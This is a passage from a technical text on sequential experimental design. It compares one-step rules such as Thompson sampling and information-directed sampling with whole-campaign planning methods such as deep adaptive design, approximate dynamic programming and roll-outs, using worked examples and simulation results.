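A simulated troubleshooting service for mobile phones gives a rough measure of the loss from one-step selection on realistic data. In *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information*, Chen, Renders and colleagues (2017) built a model with about 1,100 possible faults and 950 yes/no questions from real support records, then simulated more than 10,000 customers. EC² needed about 16% fewer questions than the usual one-step scores, including information gain. The best plan would need no more questions than EC², so planning could have saved at least as much. The model assumes that answers are independent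 once the fault is known, which excludes the dependence behind the calibration example. For campaigns with that dependence, the loss has to be estimated by simulating particular problems, such as locating a hidden source with two measurements.

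## One-step rules with long-run guarantees: Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling

In the problems so far, an experiment was valuable only for the information it gave. Often a trial also has its own payoff. For example, a chemist who tries a new catalyst on a saleable batch learns about the catalyst and earns whatever the batch is worth. In campaigns like this, some rules have long-run guarantees even though they never calculate a continuation value.

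### Trials that both teach and pay

A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of actions, called arms, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. On each trial the system picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm.

In a bandit, the greedy rule picks the arm with the highest expected reward, rather than the experiment with the highest EIG as in earlier sections. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, show how this rule gets stuck. Suppose three arms succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Under a uniform prior, the estimated success rate of each arm starts at 50%. If the first two trials use the worst arm and both succeed, its estimate rises to 75%, while the other two stay at 50%. Further trials pull the estimate towards 70%, which is still above 50%, so the rule never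 picks another arm.

If the first arm is chosen at random, the greedy rule stays with an inferior arm forever in at least 44% of campaigns. It leaves its first arm only if failures on that arm ever outnumber successes. The chance that they never do is 1 − 0.3/0.7, or 57%, for the 70% arm, and 75% for the 80% arm.

A common fix is to pick an arm at random on a small share of trials, but this wastes trials on arms that are unlikely to be the best. Suppose the first arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could easily be better. Random exploration still tries the second and third equally often.

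### Drawing a model and acting on it

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, explores more selectively. Each trial has three steps:

1. Draw one model at random from the posterior, so that more probable models come up more often.
2. Take the arm that would have the highest expected reward if that model were true.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

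Suppose arm A has had two successes and one failure, and arm B is untried. With uniform priors, the expected success rates are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the greedy rule chooses A. Thompson sampling draws a possible success rate for each arm from that arm's posterior. If it draws 0.55 for A and 0.71 for B, it chooses B. B's expected rate then rises to 0.67 after a success or falls to 0.33 after a failure.

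Before this trial, B had a 40% chance of getting the higher draw. This equals the posterior probability that B is the better arm, because Thompson sampling always picks each arm with the probability that it is best. After a success on B, the chance of picking B again is 60%, and after a failure it is 20%. In the example with 1,000 trials on each of two arms, the probabilities of picking the three arms are about 82%, 0% and 18%, so the second arm gets almost no further trials.

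Russo and colleagues simulated 10,000 campaigns with the 90%, 80% and 70% arms, and in the overwhelming majority Thompson sampling was choosing the best arm by the thousandth trial. They also simulated a commuter with 184,756 possible routes to work. Thompson sampling soon came close to the best route's travel time, while random exploration learned far more slowly. Thompson sampling did substantially worse when its model treated correlated delays on different roads as independent.

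### Why regret grows slowly

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, explain this performance by comparing what a trial costs with what it teaches. Their *information ratio* for trial t is

Γₜ = (expected regret on trial t)² / gₜ

where gₜ is the information the system expects to gain on that trial about which arm is best. A low ratio means that a trial can only be costly if it is also informative.

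The bound on total regret takes three steps. The definition makes the expected regret on trial t equal to √(Γₜ × gₜ). If the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, the total over T trials is at most √Γ times the sum of the √gₜ. For a given total of information, that sum is largest when every trial contributes equally, so it is at most √(T × total information). And the total information can't exceed H(A*), the initial entropy of the best arm A*, by the same cancellation that gives the total EIG of a campaign. Therefore

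Expected regret ≤ √(Γ × H(A*) × T)

For Thompson sampling with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most K/2. An arm contributes to expected regret only to the extent that learning it is the best arm would raise its expected reward. If that increase is large, observing the arm's reward is informative about which arm is best. Pinsker's inequality turns the gap in expected reward into a minimum amount of information, and summing over the arms introduces the factor K.

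With ten independent arms and no reason to favour any of them, H(A*) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The bound is √(5 × 2.30 × 1,000), or about 107, over 1,000 trials and about 1,073 over 100,000 trials, so the bound on average loss per trial falls from 0.107 to 0.011. A greedy system stuck on the 80% arm continues to lose 0.1 on every trial.

Prior knowledge lowers the bound. If one arm has a 91% chance of being best and the other nine have 1% each, the entropy is 0.50 nats and the bound for 1,000 trials falls to 50. The bound also falls when trying one arm gives information about others. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights, the ratio is at most d/2 however many arms there are. For a chemist choosing among a million recipes described by five features, the bound over 1,000 trials would be 186, whereas using K/2 would give a bound larger than the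 total reward that could be lost.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) applies the same argument to infinitely many trials. For ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the squared expected regrets of the individual trials sum to at most 11.5 on average. Expected regret therefore exceeds 0.1 on at most about 1,150 trials on average.

These guarantees are averages over the prior, so they assume that the prior and the model are right. They are also of little use for short campaigns: with ten arms and 20 trials, the bound on regret is 15 out of a possible 20.

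### Choosing the cheapest information

The regret bound applies to any rule whose information ratio is known. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about which action is best. This suggests *information-directed sampling*, which Russo and Van Roy (2014) define in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* as the rule that chooses, on each trial, the action probabilities that minimise the ratio. It never needs to randomise between more than two actions. Its ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's for the same history, so the same bounds apply to it.

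Their clearest example has K ordinary arms, exactly one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. A further arm pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning arm, so a single trial of it gives away the answer. With 100 ordinary arms, the first trial looks like this:

| | Expected regret | Information about the best arm | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing arm | 0.974 | 4.61 nats | 0.21 |
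| Any ordinary arm | 0.990 | 0.056 nats | 17.5 |

Information-directed sampling takes the revealing arm once and the best arm from then on, for a total regret of 0.974. Thompson sampling never takes the revealing arm, because that arm has no chance of being the best. It tries the ordinary arms one by one and accumulates an average regret of 49.5 before it finds the best one.

In this example, the plain greedy rule would also choose the revealing arm, because that arm's expected reward is 0.026, against 0.01 for an ordinary arm. The two rules would choose differently if the revealing arm gave no reward and revealed the answer in some other way. Its ratio would then be 0.22, so information-directed sampling would still choose it, but the greedy rule would not.

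In that version, the system gives up 0.01 of expected reward for information that is useful only later, which is the first mark of an agent-like system. But neither information-directed sampling nor Thompson sampling takes the number of remaining trials as an input, so that number can't change the choice between two actions, whereas it can in campaign-level planning.

A second example resembles the problem of a chemist who screens 1,024 compounds, one of them active, and can test blends. The reward is the active compound's share of the blend. Every blend has the same expected reward, but a blend of half the remaining candidates is the most informative. Information-directed sampling halves the list with each test and finds the active compound in ten tests. Thompson sampling only tests options that could be the best choice. Here those are all single compounds, so it may need about a thousand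 tests.

How a rule measures learning also matters. The *knowledge gradient* measures how much one more observation would improve the best available expected reward. Suppose one arm has a known expected reward of 1/2, and a second has an expected reward of 3/4 with probability 0.2 and 1/4 otherwise. One success on the second arm would raise its expected reward to only 0.46, so the observation can't change the choice and its knowledge gradient is zero. The rule therefore never tries the second arm and loses 0.05 per trial on average. Information-directed sampling measures learning by the reduction in entropy, which gives value even to observations that can't change the choice on their own, so it always keeps some chance of trying the second arm.

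Information-directed sampling counts only information about the best action. Russo and Van Roy show why counting other information can be harmful, using the example of a shop that can display any selection from its catalogue and wants the customer to find a favourite. Displaying everything is always best, so the shop has nothing to learn about which action to take. But if the catalogue is large enough, a rule that also counts information about the customer's full ranking will go on to leave the favourite out of the display in order to find the second favourite. Like the one-step rule that calibrated a useless instrument, it gathers information that doesn't help achieve the goal.

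A preparatory step can still defeat information-directed sampling, which would give the calibration run in the hidden-bit example no credit for information either.

### How the rules compare in simulation

Russo and Van Roy simulated at least 1,000 campaigns, each with ten arms and 1,000 trials. They drew each arm's success rate from a uniform distribution, which all the Bayesian rules used as their prior. The comparison included several *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules, which choose the arm with the highest plausible reward given the data.

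| Rule | Mean regret | Best tenth of campaigns, below | Worst tenth of campaigns, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 3.6 | 35.6 |
| Knowledge gradient, many-sample version | 18.4 | 2.9 | 46.9 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 8.5 | 40.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 13.6 | 46.4 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 0.7 | 159.0 |
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 104.2 | 154.9 |

Thompson sampling's mean regret is about a quarter of the theorem's upper bound of 107, and information-directed sampling's is about a sixth. The many-sample knowledge gradient takes into account the length of the campaign and what could be learned from repeated trials of one arm. This limited lookahead did not measurably improve on information-directed sampling, since the two methods' mean regrets differ by less than their standard errors.

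The arms here are independent, so there is no revealing arm or informative blend to exploit. The comparison also leaves out the best possible plan, which is impractical to compute for this problem, so we can't tell from it how much of the remaining 18.0 a planner would save.

### Posterior sampling for scientific goals

The same approach works when the aim is a scientific result instead of a stream of rewards. *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2018) lets the experimenter write the goal as a penalty between 0 and 1, such as the error in an estimate, that depends on the truth and on the data so far. Its method, *myopic posterior sampling*, draws one model from the posterior and runs the experiment that would leave the lowest expected penalty after the next result if that model were true.

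They tested the method on four problems. One was to estimate the viscosity and solvation energy of battery electrolytes while searching for the most conductive mixture, a combination for which they found no existing method. Another was to estimate cosmological parameters from supernova data. The method matched or beat specialised methods where those existed, and did slightly worse than a one-step rule given the true parameter values in advance. The averages come from as few as ten runs per problem.

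Their main theorem limits the total penalty in excess of that all-knowing one-step rule to

B × √(n × |X| × Ψ / 2)

where n is the number of experiments run, |X| is the number of available experiments, and Ψ is the most information that n experiments could give about the unknowns. B depends on which of three conditions the problem meets. It is 2 if extra data never hurt a system that goes on to follow the all-knowing rule. The other two conditions require that penalties depend only on recent experiments, or that a system can steadily recover from a bad start.

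With ten possible experiments and eight equally likely states of the world, the average excess per experiment is at most 0.20 over 1,000 experiments and at most 0.64 over 100. Because the penalty ranges from 0 to 1, the guarantee would be of little use to a laboratory that can run only 100 experiments.

The comparison is also with a one-step rule, and Kandasamy and colleagues acknowledge that even an all-knowing one-step rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. If returns diminish in the adaptive sense, their method achieves at least half of what the best plan would achieve with half as many experiments, minus an error term that shrinks as the campaign grows. This is weaker than the 63% guarantee of Golovin and Krause, whose greedy rule doesn't have to learn the penalty.

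### The Gittins index

For one class of bandits, the exact long-horizon solution also takes the form of a simple rule. Suppose the campaign never ends and each trial's reward counts α times as much as the previous one's, where α is a discount factor below 1. For each arm, the *Gittins index* is

the highest possible value of (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of trials until stopping)

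where the system plays only that arm and may stop whenever it likes. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes this as the best discounted average reward that the arm can offer. Gittins showed that always taking the arm with the highest index is optimal.

Suppose an untested arm has a 0.2 probability of being one that yields 1 on every trial, and otherwise yields 0 on every trial. One trial shows which kind it is, so the best plan for that arm is to stop after a failure and continue forever after a success. With α = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2, the expected discounted number of trials is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, and the index is 0.71. The system should therefore choose the untested arm over one that reliably yields 0.7, even though the untested arm's immediate expected reward is only 0.2. The index rises to 0.96 with α = 0.99 and falls to 0.2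 with α = 0.

*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) calls the resulting policy "greedy", in quotation marks, because it chooses the arm with the highest index on every trial. All the lookahead happens in computing the index, which requires solving a separate long-horizon problem for each arm. So a system that picks the highest score at every step may be planning over an unlimited horizon.

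The result requires independent arms, so it doesn't cover the revealing arm or the blended compounds. It also requires that each arm stay unchanged while the system plays another. For arms that do change, as an unfed culture does, *The Gittins Index* (2025) points to a generalisation, the *Whittle index*, which gives good policies under certain conditions.

### Where the guarantees stop

The regret bounds assume that today's action doesn't affect which options are available later. Suppose a laboratory can use up a reagent for a reward of 1 today and nothing afterwards, or use a little of it on each of 1,000 trials for a reward of 0.5 each time. A bandit rule chooses the reward of 1 and misses the total of 500. Learning more about the rewards wouldn't help, because the rule chooses the larger immediate reward even when both are known.

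Irreversible choices can also make it impossible to guarantee that a rule will do nearly as well as an all-knowing one. Kandasamy and colleagues describe a problem with two experiments, where running one of them brings the full penalty for the rest of the campaign. If nothing indicates which one it is, the first choice fails half the time. A planner would do no better, so the example shows a limit on guarantees of this kind but doesn't show that planning helps.

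Ignoring the length of the campaign can also lead to worse choices. With one trial left, information is worthless and the greedy choice is best. In the round with arms A and B, Thompson sampling would still choose B 40% of the time and lose 0.04 on average compared with the greedy choice.

Even where the guarantees hold, minimizing regret is a different goal from maximizing information. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.9, and a second has an unknown average reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling both choose the first arm every time. They have no regret because that arm is known to be best, but they gain no information. One-step selection by EIG chooses the second arm every time, so the estimate of its average becomes more precise, but the expected regret is 0.5 per trial.

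## How policies for a whole campaign are computed

Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling take little compute because they plan only one trial ahead. A laboratory with a calibration run, a single sample or a moving sensor may need a policy that plans further ahead. Such a policy is hard to compute, and Huan and colleagues report relatively few attempts to solve the problem in general form.

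### Why exact planning is out of reach

The value of the best plan for T experiments alternates between choices and averages:

V = max over d₁ of E[max over d₂ of E[… max over d_T of E[information gained] …]]

Each maximum is inside the average before it because the experimenter chooses d₂ only after seeing y₁. An exact solver must therefore find the best d₂ for every possible first result, the best d₃ for every possible pair of results, and so on. Ten designs with two outcomes each already gave ten trillion histories after ten experiments, and most instruments report a number instead of a yes or no. If we round both the setting and the reading to 100 levels, each experiment has 10,000 possible setting-reading pairs, and ten experiments have 10⁴⁰ possible histories.

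Evaluating each of those histories also takes a lot of computation. The EIG averages an expression containing log p(y | d) over outcomes, and p(y | d) is itself an average over every possible θ. Every simulated outcome therefore needs its own inner average.

Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, prove that V equals the highest value any single policy can reach. The proof works backwards from the last experiment, where no policy can beat the maximum because its choice is one of the options being maximised over, and a policy that always takes the best option matches it. The same argument then applies to each earlier experiment in turn. A system can therefore approximate the continuation value and maximise over the options at each experiment, or search among policies directly without writing down the nested maxima.

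### Fitting the continuation value backwards

*Approximate dynamic programming* keeps the recursion but replaces the exact continuation value with a fitted formula. In Huan and Marzouk's version, the state of a campaign consists of the current posterior and any relevant physical facts, such as the sensor's position. The computer stores the posterior as its values on a grid of 50 or 100 points. The formula for the continuation value is a weighted sum of the posterior mean, the logarithm of the posterior variance, the sensor position, their squares and products, and a constant. Each stage of the campaign therefore needs ten weights instead of a separate value for every history.

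The fitting goes as follows:

1. Simulate campaigns with random designs and keep the posteriors they reach.
2. Take the posteriors with one experiment left. For each, search for the best design and record its expected value.
3. Choose the weights that best reproduce the recorded values, by regression.
4. Move back one experiment and repeat, using the fitted formula as the continuation value.
5. Simulate new campaigns with the resulting policy, add their posteriors to the data and fit again.

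The last step is included because a regression is most reliable near its data, and a good policy leads to different posteriors than a random policy does. Huan and Marzouk typically took 30% of their data from random designs and 70% from the current policy.

Computation now grows in proportion to the number of experiments instead of exponentially, but the answer is approximate. Errors can build up because each fit relies on the one after it, and Huan and Marzouk warn that this build-up can be exponential. They also acknowledge that finding good features often depends on experience and trial and error. On a two-experiment problem with a known solution, their method came close to the exact optimum. However, the best designs in that problem don't depend on the experiments' results, so it doesn't test how well the method uses feedback.

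Even with the fitting done, the system has to update the posterior after each result and then search for the design with the highest sum of immediate reward and fitted continuation value. The grid is more limiting than this computation. Huan and Marzouk consider it suitable for one unknown or perhaps two. With 100 points per unknown, a grid for five unknowns would need ten billion points.

### Training a network on simulated campaigns

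*Deep adaptive design* (DAD), the method of Foster and colleagues, searches among policies directly. The policy is a neural network that takes in the history and outputs the next design. Nearly all the computation happens before the campaign, which is called *amortisation* because many later campaigns can share its cost. One round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a "true" value θ₀ from the prior.
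2. Simulate a campaign of T experiments, in which the network picks each design and the model generates each outcome from θ₀.
3. Draw L more values, θ₁ to θ_L, from the prior as alternatives.
4. Score the history by how well θ₀ explains it compared with the alternatives.
5. Adjust the network's weights to raise the score.

The score is

g = log [ p(h_T | θ₀) / average of p(h_T | θ₀), p(h_T | θ₁), …, p(h_T | θ_L) ]

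where p(h_T | θ) is the product of the likelihoods of all T outcomes. A high score means that the campaign produced data that single out the truth. Foster and colleagues prove that the average score is never more than the policy's total EIG. It rises towards the total EIG as L grows, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L. This makes it a *contrastive lower bound*, and training raises the bound.

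One run of the disease test has an EIG of 0.531 bits. With a single alternative, half the draws match the truth and score zero. In the other half, a correct test result scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits, and a wrong one scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The bound is the average over all draws, 0.266 bits, which is half the true EIG. It rises to 0.405 bits with three alternatives, and with 99 it is within 0.005 bits of the true EIG.

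The likelihood in the numerator is also one of the L + 1 terms averaged in the denominator, so the ratio can't exceed L + 1 and the score can't exceed log(L + 1). With 1,023 alternatives the limit is 10 bits, and measuring the full value of a campaign worth 20 bits would take more than a million. Near the limit, the history rules out nearly all the alternatives, so a better campaign scores barely higher and the score provides little signal for training. Leaving θ₀ out of the average gives an upper bound without this limit. Foster and colleagues use that bound to check finished policies but not to train them, because it is numerically less stable.

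Adjusting the weights requires the gradient of the score, which is how much the score changes with a small change in each weight. When outcomes are continuous, the computer can draw the measurement noise in advance, so that each outcome varies smoothly with the design before it, each new design varies smoothly with the earlier outcomes, and the score varies smoothly with them all. The chain rule then gives the gradient through all T steps, including the effect of the first design on every later one. This doesn't work for yes/no outcomes, which don't vary smoothly. In a short campaign, the computer can instead sum over every possible history, but 20 yes/no questions have about a million histories. For longer campaigns, Foster and colleagues use an estimator that adjusts the designs to make high-scoring histories more likely.

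This procedure scores the whole history at once, without computing a continuation value, a posterior or the EIG of a single experiment. Early designs improve because the gradient passes through the later ones. The resulting policy can still plan. With two measurements to locate a source on a line, a trained network took the first at about −0.4, while the exact one-step rule starts at 0, the centre of the prior. But the network outputs only a design, so users can't tell from its output how much of that design's value comes from later experiments.

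If experiments are independent given θ, the order of the results doesn't affect the posterior or the best next design. The network's structure uses this fact. One part, the *encoder*, turns each pair of design and outcome into a list of numbers. The network adds these lists, and a second part turns the sum into the next design. Ten results can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and the sum is the same for all of them, so the network doesn't have to learn that they are equivalent.

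During the campaign, the weights stay fixed. The experimenter feeds the history to the policy, runs the design it outputs, adds the result to the history and repeats. To infer θ from the data, the experimenter has to compute a posterior separately.

### Training a value estimate as well

*Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, by Wanggang Shen and Xun Huan, also trains a policy network on simulated campaigns but adds a second network that estimates Q(h, d), the expected total reward from running design d after history h and following the current policy from then on. This is an *actor-critic* method from reinforcement learning, in which the policy network is the actor and the second network is the critic.

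The two networks improve in turn. The computer simulates a batch of campaigns, with small random changes to the designs so that the data include some alternatives. It fits the value network to the rewards, then changes the policy's weights in the direction given by the *policy gradient*:

Gradient of total reward = sum over experiments of E[(change in design per change in weights) × (change in Q per change in design)]

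For example, if Q rises as a sensor moves left, the weights shift so that the policy places the sensor further left after similar histories. The gradient no longer has to pass through the simulator, so the method is easier to use with existing physics code that provides no derivatives.

The policy network also removes the search that approximate dynamic programming repeats for every design, both in training and in use. Giving the whole reward at the end, as the information gained between the prior and the final posterior, further reduces computation. Each simulated campaign then needs only one Bayesian update, because the policy network takes the raw history as input. Shen and Huan still compute that final posterior on a grid. With four unknowns, they reduced the training grid from 50 points per unknown to 20, or 160,000 points in total.

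The value network's training targets include its own predictions for the next step, so a mistake about late experiments can spread to earlier ones and push the policy towards poor designs. Because the reward comes at the end, Q combines the information already gained, the EIG of the current experiment and the continuation value. Finding the continuation value alone would require subtracting the other two. Once training ends, the system needs only the policy network.

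### Retraining during the campaign

A fixed policy has to cope with every history that could occur, while a live campaign produces only one. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, make use of this by retraining the network partway through. Their method rests on splitting the total EIG at some experiment τ:

Total EIG = EIG of the first τ experiments + E[EIG of the remaining experiments | h_τ]

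Once the first τ results are known, the first term is fixed. The best policy for the remaining experiments depends on the history so far, but not on the policy that produced it.

The system therefore starts with an ordinary DAD network. After τ experiments, it draws samples from the posterior and continues training, using those samples in place of the prior and scoring only the remaining experiments. In one set of tests, the original training took 50,000 steps and the retraining took 2,500. The ceiling of log(L + 1) now applies only to the remaining information, so the same number of alternatives can be enough for a campaign that yields more information in total.

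Retraining early means learning from little data, while retraining late leaves few experiments to improve. Hedman and colleagues found that the best time was usually just after the midpoint. A system can also retrain several times, but each additional round helps less.

### Short look-ahead and simulated roll-outs

A laboratory can also plan without training anything in advance. *Short look-ahead* solves the recursion exactly for the next few experiments and ignores the rest. This is manageable with few designs and outcomes, but Huan and Marzouk consider looking several steps ahead impractical when designs and beliefs are continuous. A search whose horizon is one step too short can also find nothing, as happened in Murjani and Patel's corridors.

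A *roll-out* evaluates each possible next design by simulating the rest of the campaign many times, using a simple base rule such as one-step selection to choose every later experiment. The system then runs the design with the highest average total. If the model is right and the averages are accurate, a roll-out does at least as well as its base rule in expectation, because the base rule's choice is always among the candidates.

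In the calibration example, one-step selection never calibrates, but a roll-out that uses it as the base rule does. After a simulated calibration run, the base rule chooses to read the bit at the right setting, so calibrating scores 1 bit, against 0.057 for starting with the crude test. Now suppose the laboratory has three experiments and must use one to prepare a reference sample before it can calibrate, and that the preparation reveals nothing. After a simulated preparation, the base rule returns to the crude test because calibrating has no immediate EIG. The roll-out therefore assigns no benefit to preparing the sample and never selects it, so it misses a plan that begins with two uninformative steps.

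Roll-outs also take a lot of computation while the campaign is running. With ten designs, ten experiments left and 1,000 simulations per design, the first decision requires 10,000 simulated campaigns. If the base rule is one-step selection, each simulated campaign needs 90 EIG calculations. That makes 900,000 calculations, which may take too long for a live experiment.

Jiang and colleagues' method, BINOCULARS, is a compromise that takes less computation. It plans all the remaining experiments as a batch, runs one of them, and replans after seeing the result. Because the batch is planned without accounting for feedback, the method can do worse than the one-step rule. In the leaking pipe example with immediate reports, the best batch puts sensors at 1/3 and 2/3. Placing either sensor first and then replanning yields 0.918 + 1 = 1.918 bits, while the one-step rule yields 2 bits.

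### Experiments on a process that keeps running

DAD assumes that experiments are independent given θ, which fails when they all act on one continuing process. In a bioreactor, the amount of sugar added in the first hour affects how many cells there are to measure in the fifth. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu extend DAD to systems like this, whose governing equations are known except for some parameters.

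The gradient now also passes through the differential equation solver, so training accounts for how each input alters the later state of the process. The network also receives the time of each result, because order now matters. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, removing the times lowered the score by 0.35 nats, while replacing the more elaborate part of the network with a simpler one of similar size lowered it by only 0.03 nats.

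The last change is that the score counts only information about chosen target parameters. In the dosing problem, the targets are the rates at which the body absorbs the drug. The rate at which the body clears the drug is a *nuisance parameter*, which affects the data but isn't of interest. The numerator of the score becomes the average likelihood over M random values of the nuisance parameters, with the targets held at their true values. The policy still adapts to the nuisance parameters when that helps. For example, after the same first dose, it gives the next one earlier to simulated patients who clear the drug quickly.

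This kind of score would also avoid rewarding the calibration of a useless instrument, as happened in the calibration example when the settings counted as quantities of interest. If the hidden bit is the target and the settings are nuisance parameters, a campaign-level score rewards calibration only when it leads to information about the bit.

This approach requires more simulation, with L + M + 2 runs of the equation solver for each training campaign. According to Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's analysis, a laboratory with eight times the computing budget should double both L and M and simulate four times as many campaigns per update.

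### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | Main requirements | Work before the campaign | Work during the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate dynamic programming | Likelihood, good features, one or two unknowns if it uses a grid | Simulation and regression | Posterior update and design search for each experiment |
| DAD | Likelihood, continuous designs, independent experiments | Network training | One pass through the network per experiment |
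| Policy gradient with a value network | Simulator, likelihood for the final posterior, continuous designs | Training of two networks | One pass through the policy network per experiment |
| Step-DAD | Same as DAD, plus samples from the posterior | Network training | Retraining at chosen points |
| Roll-out | Simulator, base rule, limited number of candidate designs | None | Many simulated campaigns per experiment |

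These requirements apply to the basic versions. Hedman and colleagues point to variants of DAD for simulators without an explicit likelihood, and to reinforcement-learning methods better suited to discrete designs.

Which method is practical often depends on when the computing is done. In one of Foster and colleagues' tests, a trained network chose 30 designs in 0.05 seconds, while a method that updated the posterior and optimised each design during the campaign took about two and a half hours. This difference matters for a survey, where a participant is waiting for the next question and the same network can serve thousands of people. It matters much less for a chemist who runs one campaign with a week between experiments, because a computer can work in the meantime.

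A trained policy can fail even if the model is right. In 10 of 5,000 simulated bioreactor runs, misleading early measurements led Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's policy to stop feeding the reactor, so the sugar ran out and the final estimates were poor. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu attribute these failures to insufficient training and report that the policy learns to avoid them with more training.

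A misspecified model is a more serious problem. Hedman and colleagues note that a fixed policy's training uses the model both to simulate histories and to judge how informative they are. If real data look unlike anything in the simulations, a DAD or policy-gradient network still outputs a design, but its training gives no reason to expect a good one. Because neither network computes a posterior during the campaign, the experimenter may not notice the mismatch. Approximate dynamic programming does update the posterior, but it may then apply its fitted formula to beliefs far from any in the regression data. A roll-out starts each decision from the real history, so it avoids unfamiliar inputs, but its simulated futures still come from the wrong model.

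Step-DAD can correct some of these errors. When Hedman and colleagues moved the true source locations away from the training prior, the information gained by the fixed policy fell to nearly zero, while the retrained policy still gained some. In that test, though, only the prior was wrong. If the likelihood is wrong, retraining still uses it to interpret the data and to simulate the remaining experiments, and Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly address misspecification.

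One-step selection also relies on the model, but a planner may base a whole campaign on a prediction about later experiments. Suppose the instrument in the calibration example drifts to a random setting after calibration, and the model doesn't include drift. The planner calibrates, reads the bit and treats its answer as certain, but that answer is wrong 44% of the time. The one-step rule, which runs two crude tests, is wrong 40% of the time but never more than 69% confident in its answer. Retraining the model between the two experiments wouldn't help the planner, because the calibration result looks the same whether or not the instrument is about to drift.

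## Simulation studies of how much planning ahead gains

Deep adaptive design (DAD) produces policies that plan for a whole series of experiments, and in simulations they often gain more information than one-step methods. But one-step methods can also choose worse experiments because of errors in computing the posterior or searching for a design, two steps that a DAD network avoids by training beforehand. A gap in performance can therefore come from the planning horizon, the quality of inference or the amount of computation, and many simulation studies report only the combined effect.

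### Gaps with more than one cause

Foster and colleagues compared DAD with one-step methods on three simulated tasks. The table gives total expected information gain (EIG) in nats, with lower bounds in the first two rows and direct estimates in the third.

| Task | Experiments | DAD | One-step method | Fixed design | Time to choose designs, DAD | Time, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 10.926 | 8.776 | 8.838 | 0.05 seconds | 2.5 hours |
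| Delay discounting | 20 | 5.021 | 4.454 | 2.518 | 0.09 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Infection rate | 4 | 2.113 | 2.076 | 2.023 | 0.005 seconds | 32 minutes |

In the first task, two sources on a plane each emit a signal that weakens with the square of the distance, and the system has to find them from 30 noisy readings of the combined signal. The one-step method gained 8.776 nats (standard error 0.143). It did no better than a fixed list of positions and only 0.47 nats better than random ones, even though it could use all earlier readings to choose the next position. Earlier readings are clearly useful for choosing positions. DAD's network moves in a spiral until it detects a strong signal, then takes several readings close together near the source.

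Poor inference is the most likely explanation for the one-step method's poor performance. A reading gives a source's approximate distance but not its direction, so even a single source on a line has two likely locations, one on each side of the sensor. Foster and colleagues suggest that posteriors with several peaks may be one reason the one-step method did badly. With the upper bounds also taken into account, DAD gained between 1.86 and 3.61 nats more than the one-step method, apart from sampling error. A one-step method with an accurate posterior might have closed anywhere from very little to most of that gap.

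The second task is a psychology experiment made up of questions such as "Would you prefer £90 today or £100 in 30 days?" The unknowns are how steeply a person discounts delayed rewards and how variable their answers are. DAD gained 0.567 nats more than the one-step method, so its final region of plausible values was roughly 43% smaller. Foster and colleagues also trained a network for only ten questions, which gained about 4.07 nats. If we draw a straight line between DAD's totals for ten and twenty questions, DAD would match the one-step method's twenty-question total after about 14 questions.

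Saving six questions out of twenty would be valuable, but planning ahead may not account for all of the saving. The one-step method, Badapted, approximated the posterior with only 100 sample points. Both methods soon settled on questions whose two offers were about equally attractive to the participant, so they may have differed more in how precisely they found those questions than in how far ahead they planned.

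The third task is to estimate how fast an infection spreads by choosing when to count the infected people in a group of 50. Here the gap was 0.037 nats, with a standard error of about 0.035, so it could easily be due to chance. If real, it would be equivalent to about 8% more data. Another one-step method needed more than seven hours to choose four designs, so Foster and colleagues ran it only once. That run gained 1.590 nats, against 1.779 for DAD in a matching run. But the gain varied by about 0.8 nats between simulated campaigns, so a single run is very weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

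The times in the table exclude training. For the hidden sources, DAD's network trained on 100 million simulated campaigns, in 50,000 rounds of 2,000.

### Changing only the horizon

Foster and colleagues give two possible reasons for DAD's advantage: it avoids approximating the posterior, and it takes later experiments into account. They demonstrate the second on the earlier problem with one source on a line and two measurements. This problem is small enough to compute the best one-step design by numerical integration, over a grid of 300 sensor positions and 600 source positions, so poor inference can't explain any shortfall in its performance.

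The one-step rule takes its first measurement at 0. The source is then equally likely to be on either side, so the rule is equally likely to go left or right for its second measurement. The network starts at about −0.4 and then always searches to the right.

Suppose the first reading puts the source 1 unit away from the sensor. If the sensor is at 0, the source is equally likely to be at −1 or 1. If the sensor is at −0.4, the candidate locations are −1.4 and 0.6, and the prior makes the second about 2.2 times as likely as the first. The network gets less information from the first reading, but that reading indicates which side to search.

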